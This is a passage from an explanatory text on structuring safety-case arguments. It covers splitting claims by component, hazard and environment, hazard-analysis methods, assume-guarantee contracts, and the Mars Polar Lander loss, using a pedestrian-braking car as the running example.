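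In the braking example, fixing one hazard can make the other worse, even though the two cannot occur at the same moment, because one requires a pedestrian in the car's path and the other a clear road. Suppose the engineers reduce false alarms by making the decision unit wait for three more images before it orders hard braking. At 30 images per second, this takes a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 1.4 metres towards a real pedestrian. The engineers therefore have to check both subclaims again after changing the design to satisfy one of them.

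### Two meanings of "life-cycle phase"

Authors use "phase" to mean either a period in the system's life or a stage in building it. In the first sense, each subclaim describes the system during a different period. Adelard gives this example: "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation." For a nuclear reactor, Rushby suggests one subclaim about safety in operation and another about the disposal plan. The side-claim is that the listed periods cover the reactor's whole life, but a reader might ask about construction or the years between shutdown and disposal.

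Rushby also describes a finer division of time, in which a property is true when the system starts and remains true thereafter. Engineers often establish the second part by mathematical induction:

> P holds at the start, and whenever P holds before a step, it holds after that step.

P therefore holds after any number of steps. Suppose an infusion pump must never give more than a set amount of a drug in a day. At midnight it has given nothing that day, so the property holds. Before each dose, the pump adds the dose to the day's total and withholds it if the sum is over the limit, so every dose preserves the property. The side-claim is that the engineers have considered every kind of step. If a power cut resets the stored total to zero after the patient has received some of the drug, the pump can exceed the limit even though the proof about doses is correct.

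In the second sense of "phase", the subclaims are about people's work. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out a University of York method with six stages. The developers define the component's role in the system, turn the system's safety requirements into requirements on the learned model, prepare the data, train the model, verify it on data not used in its development, and deploy it. At the end of each stage, they fill in part of the safety argument. If a stage fails, they may have to return to an earlier one.

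The top claim in the AMLAS argument is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. Paterson and colleagues split this claim between development and deployment, and explicitly assume that the wider safety process has allocated the right requirements. If that process missed a requirement, the developers could carry out all six stages perfectly and still produce an unsafe component.

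Errors can also arise between stages. Paterson and colleagues set three safety requirements for their stop-sign detector. It must detect a sign on the car's planned path in 95 per cent of the images taken within 80 metres of the sign, report nonexistent signs in fewer than 1 per cent of images, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The next stage replaces these requirements with a single target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a standard score between 0 and 1 that falls when the model misses signs, reports false ones or places them badly.

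A detector could find 92 per cent of the signs, all of them within 80 metres, place them accurately and never raise a false alarm. It would score about 0.92 and meet the target, but it would fail the first safety requirement. Paterson and colleagues' argument includes a separate subclaim that the model's requirements are a valid development of the original ones, and they say that the developers must justify the threshold by showing that it ensures all three safety requirements are met. Their illustrative threshold of 0.90 would fail that check.

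The data stage has a similar gap. The example car will drive in Britain, but the images come from Germany, so the developers remove any that show signs not found on British roads. The remaining images meet the written requirement that every sign in them be one found on British roads. But Germans drive on the right, so most of these signs will be on the opposite side of the road from where a British car would meet them. This may affect the detector, and meeting the written requirement doesn't show whether it does.

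Many of the subclaims in AMLAS are about the product, for example that the model meets its performance requirements on the verification data, and the argument depends mostly on these. Subclaims about the work, such as that the development process was appropriate, mainly give readers a reason to trust the others. Problems arise when a claim about the work is used in place of a claim about the product. Rushby objects to this in the GSN control-system example, because one of its two top subgoals is about hazards and the other is about a method, and the argument does not connect them. Rushby's revision moves the claims about rigour down into the analysis of the particular hazards that depend on the software.

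The stages involve a lot of work, even for a claim about one component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a real counterpart to the braking example, the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system. It reports that the AMLAS process results in 34 separate items of safety evidence. The manufacturer of a whole car would still need evidence about the brakes and about what happens to the lorry behind.

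In SACE, the top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but Hawkins and colleagues restrict their guidance to work done before deployment. Anyone who follows it needs other support for the claim that the system stays safe after deployment, such as plans for maintenance and monitoring.

### The splits side by side

| Split by | What the author divides | Subclaims, with an example | Side-claim | Typical failure |
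|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The parts of the system | Each part does its job: the brakes deliver the deceleration ordered | These are all the parts, and joined in this way they give the system the property | An unlisted part, or trouble where parts meet |
| Architecture | The parts and the design that joins them | The design prevents interference, and each part works if undisturbed: programs on a partitioned processor | The design prevents every kind of interference that the other subclaims ignore | The parts share something outside the partitions |
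| Function | What the system does | Each function is safe: warning, slowing, holding still | The list is complete, and the functions do not disturb each other | Two functions work against each other |
| Attribute | The property | The system has each narrower property: confidentiality, integrity, availability | Together these amount to the property, and one version of the system has them all | The definition is too narrow, or the evidence comes from different settings |
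| Operating environment | The surroundings | The system is safe in each: ground, air, transition | The list covers all surroundings, including mixtures | An untested mixture, such as fog in the dark |
| Mode | The system's behaviour | The system is safe in each mode: takeoff, climb, cruise | There are no other modes, and changes between modes are safe | The system is in the wrong mode for its surroundings |
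| Configuration | The versions of the system | Each version is safe: 36 variants of a pump | People use no other version | An update or alteration creates a new version |
| Hazard | The ways in which harm could arise | The system controls each hazard, alone and in combination: missed and false braking | There are no other hazards or combinations | A missing hazard, or two that interact |
| Time in the system's life | The system's history | The property holds in each period: operation, disposal | The periods or steps cover the whole life | An unlisted event, such as a power cut |
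| Development stage | The work of building the system | People did each stage well: the six stages of AMLAS | Good work at these stages is enough for the property | Every stage passes and the product is unsafe |

### Three splits of the braking claim

The manufacturer's original split by component is convenient when different suppliers make the parts, and it draws attention to whether each part gives the next one what it needs. But none of its four subclaims mentions the car braking hard on a clear road, so an assessor had to raise that possibility as a defeater.

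If the manufacturer splits by hazard instead, the subclaims become:

1. The car brakes in time when a pedestrian is in its path.
2. The car does not brake hard when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind.
3. The car remains safe when the two situations follow each other closely.

False braking now has its own subclaim, and so does the sequence in which the car brakes for a shadow, releases the brakes and then meets a real pedestrian. Forgetting the parking computer no longer invalidates the step. If that computer can make the car brake hard on a clear road, the second subclaim is false, whichever part causes it. The new weakness is that the list of hazards may be incomplete. A car that stops correctly for a pedestrian might stop on a tram line, and none of the three subclaims covers the tram.

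A split by environment can reveal a weakness that an overall figure hides. Suppose the detector must find 95 per cent of pedestrians, and nine tenths of the test images show daylight. If it finds 99 per cent of pedestrians by day and 60 per cent at night, its overall figure is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 60 = 95.1 per cent. The subclaim in the component split is then true, even though the detector misses two in five pedestrians after dark. If daylight and darkness had separate subclaims, the one for darkness would clearly lack support. But each of these subclaims only repeats "acceptably safe" for a smaller part of the day, so the author still needs another split below to say what could go wrong at night.

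### The order of nested splits

Most arguments therefore use several splits, one beneath another. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017), which draws on students' course assignments, reports that safety case writers can split first by functions and components and then by hazards, or the reverse. Either way, the requirements and design solutions come last.

The order of the splits changes the intermediate claims and the side-claims, even though with two hazards and four components either order seems to lead to the same eight subclaims at the bottom. If the hazards come first, the delays of the camera, detector, decision unit and brakes appear together under the claim "the car brakes in time when a pedestrian is in its path", and a reader can add them up against a single deadline. If the components come first, the detector gets its own branch, with a subclaim that it marks pedestrians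 quickly enough. How quickly is enough depends on how much time the other three parts take. The author therefore has to divide the deadline among the parts before writing any of the four branches, and can justify that division only in the side-claim at the top.

Putting components first also has an advantage, because it keeps all the detector's duties in one branch, where a reader can see that meeting its limit on misses makes its limit on false alarms harder to meet. If hazards come first, misses and false alarms are in different branches, and the author could support them with tests at different sensitivity settings without anyone noticing.

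Hawkins and colleagues begin with the operating context, then take the hazardous scenarios, and finally work down through the levels of the design. This order seems better for a whole vehicle, because a reviewer can check fairly quickly whether all the detector's test results come from the same setting but would find it hard to notice an interaction between components that appears in no branch. A company that sells only detectors has to start from its component and rely on the car maker to have worked out the right requirements.

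## Whether the list of hazards or cases is complete

Whichever split comes first, most arguments at some point split a claim over a list, and the author can write subclaims only for items that somebody has thought of. In the control-system example from the GSN standard, which Rushby reproduces, one goal is "All identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated". It has three subgoals, one for each hazard the developers identified. If the subgoals are true, so is this goal, because the word "identified" limits it to the hazards on the list. But the goal above it is that the system is acceptably safe to operate, and an unidentified hazard can still hurt people. The argument rules out unidentified hazards only by assuming that "All hazards have been identified", and it gives no evidence for that assumption.

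The word "identified" also makes the goal easier to meet after a poor search, because a team that finds three hazards in an afternoon has fewer to address than one that finds thirty in a month.

Elsewhere in the current edition, SCSC makes "All relevant hazards are identified" a goal, and Rushby supports the equivalent claim by citing the hazard analysis. The strength of that support depends on how many of the hazards such analyses find in practice.

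### How engineers produce the list

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. In the version used in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), analysts divide the system into components and note each one's purpose. They ask how each component could fail, why, and what would happen to the whole system. Then they score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and detectability, multiply the scores to set priorities, and choose countermeasures. For the braking system, they might record in one row of the resulting table that the camera freezes, the detector receives an old image, and the car does not brake for a pedestrian who has just stepped out.

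In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a leader takes five or six analysts through the intended design to find ways the system could deviate from it. They use prompts such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". For braking force, "more" might make them think of a car that skids, and "less" of one that stops too late.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has been developing since 2004, treats accidents as failures of control. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram showing which parts send commands to which others and what feedback they receive. For every command, they consider four ways in which it could cause harm:

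1. The controller does not give the command when it should.
2. The controller gives the command when it should not, or gives an incorrect one.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The analysts then look for causes of each harmful case. For the command "brake hard", these questions lead to the manufacturer's two hazards, missed braking and false braking. They also suggest a new one, in which the car starts to brake but releases the brakes while the pedestrian is still in front of it. All three hazards can occur without any part breaking.

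The questions are fairly thorough for any command in the diagram, but engineers won't ask about the parking computer's commands if they leave it out of the diagram. FMEA depends in the same way on the list of components, and its table has no natural place for an accident in which every component works as specified. Even so, the methods make the problem easier, because engineers can check a list of components against the wiring diagram and purchase records, whereas there is no such record of all the hazards.

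### What the methods find on the same system

Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA to a car system that they had already analysed with STPA. The system resembles the braking example, except that it warns the driver first and brakes only if the driver does not react. They found 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA, and concluded that the two methods give similar results.

The two lists are similar in length but differ in content. When the researchers matched the hazards, 11 appeared in both lists, 11 only in the STPA list and 8 only in the FMEA list. (Their diagram shows 9 hazards for STPA alone, apparently because two of the STPA hazards each match two from FMEA.) Merging the matches gives 30 hazards, so a team using only STPA would have missed 8 and a team using only FMEA would have missed 11. Three of those 11 involve a false signal that makes the car brake unnecessarily, the same hazard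 that was missing from the manufacturer's split by component.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both analyses missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. FMEA accounts for 19 of the 30 merged hazards, and STPA had found 11 of those 19, or 58 per cent. If STPA found the same share of all the hazards that exist, the total is

> 22 × 19 / 11 = 38.

This would leave eight hazards that neither analysis found. The estimate assumes that hazards missed with one method are no harder than average to find with the other. That is doubtful because some hazards are hard to find with either method, so 38 is probably too low. For example, neither list includes human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system involves little human input, but a driver could come to rely on the automatic brakes and stop watching the road.

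Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared three methods using 21 students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. One of these methods, fault tree analysis, starts from a hazard that somebody has already named and works back to the smallest sets of events that could cause it. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used each method once, on the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They had two hours of training and two hours of work for each task, and at the end each group agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

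| Method | Average share of all requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3 per cent | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6 per cent | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1 per cent | 88 minutes |

STPA took longest but still produced the most requirements per minute. However, each method's share of the total does not show how much that method missed, because the total leaves out requirements that the students did not find with any of the three methods. The three shares also add up to exactly 100 per cent, which can happen only if no requirement appeared on two lists or if Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted repeated requirements more than once. It seems safest to read the result as a comparison of list lengths, based on three lists per method.

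Some other comparisons come from people with a stake in the result. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe one by Leveson and colleagues, who compared STPA with the recommended process for civil aircraft, using a wheel brake system. With STPA, they identified hazards that the aircraft process omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces an extension, DeepSTPA, and reports that ordinary STPA revealed only some of the hazards found with DeepSTPA. DeepSTPA also covers control actions during the development of a learned component, which makes it slower and more complex.

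The case for using more than one method holds whichever method is best. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, discuss combining methods to analyse automatic emergency braking. The results from Sulaman and colleagues support using more than one, since either of their two methods alone would have missed at least a quarter of the hazards that the two found together.

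### Combinations of hazards

Even a complete list of single hazards is not enough, because the argument also has to cover their combinations. Twenty hazards have 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and

> 2²⁰ − 21 = 1,048,555

combinations of two or more. Nobody can write a million subclaims, so the author needs a good reason to leave most of them out.

One possible reason is that large combinations are rare. Suppose each of the twenty hazards has a one in a thousand chance of arising in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that three particular hazards all arise in that year is one in a billion. There are 1,140 ways to choose three hazards from twenty, so the chance that any three arise is at most 1,140 in a billion, or about one in 880,000. This figure also covers every larger combination, since any four hazards include three. If the manufacturer can tolerate that risk even if the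 harm is the worst possible, this one calculation covers all 1,048,365 combinations of three or more hazards.

The same calculation for pairs gives at most 190 in a million, or about one in 5,300, which may be too high to ignore. The author then has to look at individual pairs. Some cannot occur together or in quick succession. Others do not share a component, a power supply, a safeguard, a person who has to respond, or anything else. Two warnings that a driver could easily handle separately do share the driver, who may be unable to handle both at once. The author also needs evidence that the remaining pairs do not interact, since engineers may not know everything that two hazards share.

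All these figures assume independence. A storm can both blind the camera and make the road slippery, so the chance of both happening together is far higher than the product of their separate chances.

Engineers also need a method that can reveal combinations of causes. A general limitation of FMEA, according to Sulaman and colleagues, is that analysts consider only a single cause of each effect. A fault tree shows combinations of causes, but only for a hazard already on the list.

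Some dangerous combinations contain no failures, so an engineer who lists only failures will miss them. Bloomfield and colleagues consider a system with two redundant subsystems, A and B, either of which is enough for safety. They ask for three subclaims, covering A working alone, B working alone, and both working. The third is needed because two working subsystems might interfere with each other. For example, two computers in a car might each be able to steer it safely around an obstacle, but one by going left and the other by going right.

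### Adding "everything else" to the list

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an "everything else" subclaim, which would complete any list. In the braking argument, this subclaim might be that the system controls every hazard other than missed and false braking. The step is then valid by logic alone, since every hazard is either on the list or not.

To support the new subclaim, the manufacturer would cite much the same hazard analysis as for the side-claim that no other hazards exist, so a reader who doubted the side-claim has just as much reason to doubt the subclaim. The new arrangement may even mislead, because "everything else" looks like one item among many when it could contain most of the danger.

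However, the two claims differ slightly. If even one other hazard exists, the side-claim that there are none is false, but the subclaim that the system controls all other hazards can still be true, because a safeguard may work against causes that its designers never thought of. Suppose an infusion pump draws from a reservoir that holds no more of the drug than a patient can safely receive in a day, and a nurse refills it once a day. No software fault, power cut or unforeseen event can then make the pump give the patient an overdose.

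Such a safeguard lets the author cite something specific under "everything else", but it covers only one kind of harm. The small reservoir does not help a patient who receives too little of the drug, and it might make that hazard worse if the nurse is late. The manufacturer of the braking system has a similar problem. Limiting how long the car can brake hard would reduce the harm from false braking, but it could also prevent the car from braking long enough to avoid a real pedestrian.

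### Estimating what nobody has seen

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, addresses harm that occurs without any fault in the system. The cause may be that a sensor or an algorithm has reached its limits, or that people have misused the system in a foreseeable way. Engineers using the standard think of driving scenarios in four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
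| Known | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, and the car stops | The detector often misses pedestrians at night |
| Unknown | An odd situation that nobody has considered, which the car would handle | A life-sized photograph on the back of a bus, before anyone has noticed that the car brakes for it |

For known hazardous scenarios, engineers can test the car and change the design until the risk is acceptable. They search for unknown ones with varied simulations and long drives in ordinary traffic. Once someone finds the bus photograph, it becomes a known hazardous scenario that engineers can work on. The standard requires the manufacturer to argue that the remaining risk meets a criterion set in advance, but not to prove that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain. One way to argue this is to drive a target distance without a harmful event.

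If harmful events occur independently and at a steady rate, driving N kilometres without one shows with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/N per kilometre. To support a claim of less than one harmful event per ten million kilometres, the cars would need to drive about 30 million kilometres without one. This test includes harm from unlisted hazards, so it doesn't require a complete list. But it requires a great deal of driving, and may have to start again if the software changes.

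A different calculation estimates how often new types of event will turn up. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it from their wartime work on codebreaking, and it needs only two numbers:

> chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of events.

Suppose the manufacturer's test cars have logged 500 events in which the system braked wrongly or failed to brake. Engineers sort them by cause, and 12 causes appear only once. The estimated chance that the next event will have a cause not yet seen is 12/500, or 2.4 per cent.

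This works because each logged event can be compared with the other 499. Twelve of the 500 events are the only ones of their type, so each of those would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. If the next event comes from the same conditions as the logged ones, it should have about the same chance of being new.

An estimate of 2.4 per cent would be useful evidence against a claim that the list of causes is complete, but weaker evidence for a claim that it is nearly complete. Only 12 causes appear exactly once, and chance could easily have made that number 8 or 16. The number also depends on how the engineers sort the events. It will be lower if they count all shadows as one cause than if they separate the shadows of trees, bridges and lamp posts.

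More importantly, the estimate assumes that conditions do not change. If the cars collected all 500 events in summer, the estimate does not cover snow. A new version of the detector may fail in new ways on the same roads. The log may also omit some events, for example if the car records every time it brakes but not every time it passes close to a pedestrian without detecting them. The 2.4 per cent measures how often new types occur, not how much harm they do, which might range from light braking to a death.

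### Challenging the list

An assessor who suspects that a list is incomplete can attach a defeater to the side-claim. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an electrician has installed a new light. The parent claim is that the light is OK, and the subclaims are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. The side-claim is that these are the only cases that need considering, and the defeater is that some cases have been overlooked.

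In this example, the investigation shows that the objection is partly valid. The three subclaims establish that the light works now, but the owner presumably wants it to work next month as well, and the bulb, the switch or the wiring might fail soon. The electrician can show that the bulb is a long-life LED, but has no such evidence yet for the switch or the wiring. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore recommend changing the parent claim to say that the light works now and will keep working for a stated time. The argument can then be split into "now" and "future" branches, and the defeater marked as addressed.

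The electrician listed the right parts but overlooked time. Going through the parts again might not have revealed this, so an assessor should also ask what assumptions the list depends on.

The objection that the list overlooks cases is much harder to refute than to confirm, because one overlooked case confirms it, while refuting it requires showing that there are none. Even if the electrician also produced good evidence about the future of the switch and the wiring, the defeater would still count as unsupported, not false, under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, because there might be other reasons to think the list is incomplete. An unsupported defeater still blocks the claim it challenges. The electrician would need a positive argument that the list is complete, which the side-claim already required.

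A specific defeater is easier to settle than a general suspicion that the list is incomplete. Suppose someone objects that the braking argument overlooks the parking computer. An engineer can check whether the computer is connected to the brakes, and if it isn't, the objection is false. Assessors should therefore turn a general suspicion into specific objections where they can, although refuting those objections does not remove the general suspicion.

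Software can detect some specific flaws in an argument. Murugesan and colleagues point out that the argument for Tim being a safe driver contains no claim about the condition of his car. Their logic program could report this omission, but only if somebody had already written a rule requiring such a claim.

GSN handles these challenges less strictly. An author cannot attach support to a GSN assumption, but the current standard allows an assessor to challenge one, such as "All hazards have been identified". If the challenge succeeds, SCSC leaves it to expert judgment how much of the argument is affected. In one of its examples, a goal loses one of its three supporting goals and remains valid, though with weaker support. This may be reasonable when the three are separate lines of evidence for the same claim, but it would be a mistake when each covers a different hazard, because losing one leaves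 nothing to show that the system controls that hazard.

When nobody can refute the suspicion that something is missing, the people writing the assurance argument can accept it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby explicitly allow this for a missing or unknown case. The writers must show that the risk of setting the doubt aside is below a threshold, considering how likely they are to be wrong and the worst consequences if they are. They must also consider how many such doubts there are. Ten minor warnings from a program that analyses code might be acceptable, for example, but a hundred might not.

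This test works better for a known warning than for an unknown hazard. An engineer can read the warning and work out the worst that could follow from it. An unidentified hazard might cause a death, and no one can rule that out by studying a hazard they haven't identified. The risk has to be limited in some other way. A long record of operation can support the claim that harmful surprises are rare, as long as conditions stay the same. Safeguards such as the small reservoir can limit the harm from a surprise. Without either, there is no good basis for calling the doubt acceptable, however careful the search for hazards was.

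## Whether a property of the components holds for the system

A split by component can fail even when it lists every component, because the subclaims are about individual components and the parent claim is about the whole system. Before splitting a claim this way, an author needs to know whether a property that holds for each component also holds for the system.

### Properties that carry over, add up or disappear

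Properties carry over most easily from a component to the system when they forbid an event inside a single component, such as a runtime exception in the decision unit's program. Even these can fail if something else in the car alters the program or its memory.

Besides protecting the program's memory, partitioning can by itself establish a few properties of the whole system. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, gives the example of a computer that handles both secret and unclassified data. If the partitions leave no path from the secret program to the unclassified one, no information can flow that way, whatever the two programs do. Many real systems have to let some information out through a third program that removes the secret parts. The partitions then ensure that nothing bypasses this program, but somebody still has to show that it removes all the secret parts.

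Other properties weaken by a known amount with each part. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. An analysis with privacy loss ε includes enough random noise that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If a hospital publishes two such analyses, each with its own noise, the probability of any pair of results changes by a factor of at most

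> e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂),

so the losses add up. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a factor of about 1.11, and ten analyses with that loss have a total loss of 1, or a factor of about 2.72. The hospital can therefore argue from the separate losses to the total, with a side-claim that it has counted every analysis of the same data.

A system can lack a property that all its components have. One such property is noninterference, a computer security property which requires that people without clearance see nothing that depends on secret activity. In the 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy a version of noninterference and still leak secrets when they are connected.

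Machine A counts the secret messages it receives or sends. At some point it publicly announces "stop", followed by whether its count is odd or even. Because it sends messages at unpredictable times, the announcement reveals nothing about how many it received. If the count is odd, A may have received three messages and sent two, or received four and sent three. Machine B works the same way, except that it waits for A's "stop" before announcing whether its own count is odd or even, and it also leaks nothing on its own.

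When the two machines are connected, every message A sends goes to B and every message B sends goes to A. Only A receives secret messages from outside. Both machines count each message that passes between them, so their counts differ by the number of messages from outside. If A announces "odd" and B announces "even", anyone listening knows that an odd number of secret messages came in. The unpredictable messages no longer hide this, because both machines count them.

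McCullough proposed a stricter property, called restrictiveness, that does hold for a system connected in this way if it holds for each component. John McLean later showed that whether a property carries over to the whole system depends on how the components are connected as well as on the property. Some versions of noninterference carry over when messages pass in only one direction from component to component, but not when they also flow back, as they do between A and B.

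Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento found comparable failures in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018). They studied individual fairness, which requires that people who are alike for the purpose at hand have similar chances. In one setting, advertisers compete for the same space. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally qualified for a job, and Ann has a baby. An employer bids one dollar to show either of them a vacancy. A nappy seller bids two dollars for Ann and nothing for Ben, which is fair because only Ann is likely to need nappies. If a website always shows the highest bidder's advertisement, Ben sees the vacancy and Ann never does, although both advertisers bid fairly.

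### Contracts between components

Noninterference and individual fairness fail in these examples because the subclaims leave out how the parts affect each other. Engineers can include this by giving each component a contract, which consists of a guarantee and the assumptions under which it holds. The argument then has three stages:

1. Show that each component delivers its guarantee whenever its assumptions hold.
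2. Discharge every assumption, by showing that it follows from other components' guarantees or from facts about the environment.
3. Show that the guarantees together entail the claim about the system.

Writing Aᵢ and Gᵢ for the assumptions and guarantee of component i, E for the facts about the environment and C for the system claim, the rule is:

> E implies C if Aᵢ implies Gᵢ for every component, E and the other components' guarantees together imply each Aᵢ, E and G₁, …, Gₙ together imply C, and the assumptions do not depend on each other in a circle.

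Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), a set of slides about software that checks such arguments, has an example with three small components, here called X, Y and Z. X and Y each assume an input below 20. X guarantees an output below twice its input, and Y guarantees an output below its input plus 15. Z assumes nothing and adds its two inputs. The claim is that the system's output stays below 50 if its input is below 10.

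Suppose the system's input goes to X, X's output goes to Y and Z, and Y's output goes to Z. If all the numbers are whole, the input is at most 9 and X's output is at most 17. This satisfies Y's assumption, so Y's output is at most 31 and Z's is at most 17 + 31 = 48, and the system claim holds. If decimals are allowed, an input of 9.9 lets X produce 19.7 and Y produce 34.6, which add up to 54.3. The system claim is then false even though every component meets its contract. With this wiring, the argument therefore needs a side-claim that the numbers are whole.

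McGeorge and Glomsrud recommend giving each link between a guarantee and an assumption its own module in the assurance case. The brake engineers can then write their module without knowing which other components depend on the brakes. If the manufacturer switches to different brakes, it needs a new brake module and new arguments for the links to it, but the other modules can stay as they are.

In the braking example, consider a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour towards a pedestrian who is standing in the road. The decision unit guarantees that it orders full braking at least 15 metres before the pedestrian. The brakes guarantee a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared within 0.2 seconds of the order. The car travels about 2.8 metres before the brakes take hold and another 12 while it stops, so 15 metres is just enough. The two contracts also contain assumptions:

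| Component | Assumption | What discharges it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision unit | The detector marks the pedestrian at least 20 metres away | The detector's guarantee |
| Decision unit | The brakes reach 8 metres per second squared within 0.2 seconds | The brakes' guarantee |
| Brakes | Orders arrive in the agreed format | The decision unit's guarantee |
| Brakes | The road is dry | Nothing |

No component can keep the road dry, and the environment does not always satisfy the assumption either, because it rains in cities. If the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs about 22 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian. The manufacturer could lower the brakes' guaranteed deceleration to 5 metres per second squared, which the brakes can deliver on wet and dry roads, and have the decision unit order braking at 23 metres. The detector would then have to mark pedestrians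 from more than 20 metres away, so the contracts for the brakes, the decision unit and the detector would all change.

An assumption about the physical world led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly after launch. On Ariane 5, a number related to this speed became too large for the space the program allotted to it, and the navigation computers shut down. In *Compositional Certification*, Rushby cites the accident to argue that a component's interface should include assumptions about the physical system.

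### Assumptions that depend on each other

The decision unit's contract relies on the brakes, and the brakes' contract relies on the decision unit. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, warns that reasoning from contracts that rely on each other is "circular and potentially unsound". Suppose the decision unit guarantees to send an order if the brakes have reported that they are ready, and the brakes guarantee to report that they are ready if the decision unit has sent an order. Using each guarantee to discharge the other's assumption does not prove that the order and the report will occur, because "if P then Q" and "if Q then P" are both true when P and Q are both false. The decision unit and the brakes can wait for each other forever without breaking their contracts.

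One repair is to make each guarantee depend only on what the other component did earlier. Suppose that both guarantees hold at the start, and that:

G₁ and G₂ each hold at step n + 1 if the other has held at every step up to n.

If either guarantee ever failed, there would be a first step at which one did. Both would have held at every earlier step, so by the rule both would hold at that step too, which is a contradiction. So neither guarantee ever fails. For example, the decision unit might guarantee that it never orders more than the permitted deceleration as long as the brakes' past speed reports were in range, and the brakes might guarantee that they never report a speed out of range as long as past orders were permitted.

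This proof works for guarantees that something bad never happens, because if such a guarantee fails, it fails at some first moment. A guarantee that the decision unit will eventually send an order has no such moment, since the unit can always send one later. To fix the waiting example, the engineers have to let one component act first. The brakes could report that they are ready when the driver starts the car, whether or not an order has arrived.

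Circularity can also arise in arguments without formal contracts. Rushby notes that some subclaims make sense only if others in the same step are true, and proposes that readers interpret each subclaim assuming the earlier ones are true. No subclaim can then depend on a later one, which prevents circularity.

Engineers may also not know what a component assumes. In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby studies a common safeguard in which two identical processors perform the same calculation and a checker passes on the result only if they agree. One obvious assumption is that two faulty processors will not produce the same wrong answer. To find others, Rushby used a program that searched for any way a wrong answer could get past the checker. Each time it found one, Rushby added an assumption to exclude that case and ran the search again. The search ended with four assumptions.

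In one case it uncovered, both processors work perfectly, but the part that distributes the input sends them different wrong values that happen to lead to the same wrong result. In a car, a pedestrian might be 12 metres away while one processor receives a distance of 40 metres and the other 60. Both correctly calculate that the car need not brake for anyone that far away, so the checker accepts their matching answers. Rushby's fix is for the processors to send their inputs to the checker as well, which would reveal the difference between 40 and 60. This does not help if both processors receive 40, so an argument for the safeguard still needs a subclaim about the distributor.

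### Contracts for components that have failed

The brakes' guarantee describes brakes that work. An argument for safety also has to cover what happens when they don't, so *Modular Certification* extends contracts to failures. Each component gets a normal guarantee at level 0 and weaker guarantees at levels 1, 2 and so on for increasingly serious faults. The engineers then show, for every level i, that:

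> If a component's own faults are no worse than level i, and every component it interacts with delivers a guarantee of level i or better, then it delivers a guarantee of level i or better.

This prevents what Rushby calls a domino effect, in which a fault in one component causes a worse one in another. Suppose that one of the car's two brake circuits leaks and the available deceleration falls to 4 metres per second squared. A suitable level 1 guarantee would be that the decision unit orders braking earlier and warns the driver. But if the unit treated the slow response as a sensor error and switched itself off, the car would lose all automatic braking instead of only half its braking force.

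The levels affect the design as well as the argument. If the decision unit waits for the brakes to acknowledge each order before it processes another image, it will stop when the brakes' computer fails, because the acknowledgment will never come. Rushby therefore advises against letting one component control another's progress. The decision unit should keep running and be ready to act safely without recent data from the brakes.

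These contracts cover only the influences they mention, so the argument also needs partitioning to rule out the others. Rushby points out that engineers cannot rely on a failed program to respect boundaries, so something outside the program has to enforce them. In aircraft, a specially designed communication network and an operating system that separates the programs often do this.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

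NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. It was not designed to transmit during its descent, so the cause of its loss is uncertain. But *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, found "compelling evidence" that the engines shut down too early.

The lander was supposed to descend on a parachute and then on its engines. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor that gave a signal when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software read every sensor once every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row from the same sensor. It could shut down the engines only once the radar had measured a height of 40 metres. JPL reconstructed the probable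 sequence:

1. At about 1,500 metres, the legs unfolded. The movement caused brief false signals from the sensors.
2. At least one signal lasted long enough for two readings, and the software recorded a touchdown.
3. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software tested whether any sensor was stuck on. The false signals had ended, so the sensors passed.
4. The software had never cleared the recorded touchdown, so it shut down the engines. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22, instead of the planned 2.4.

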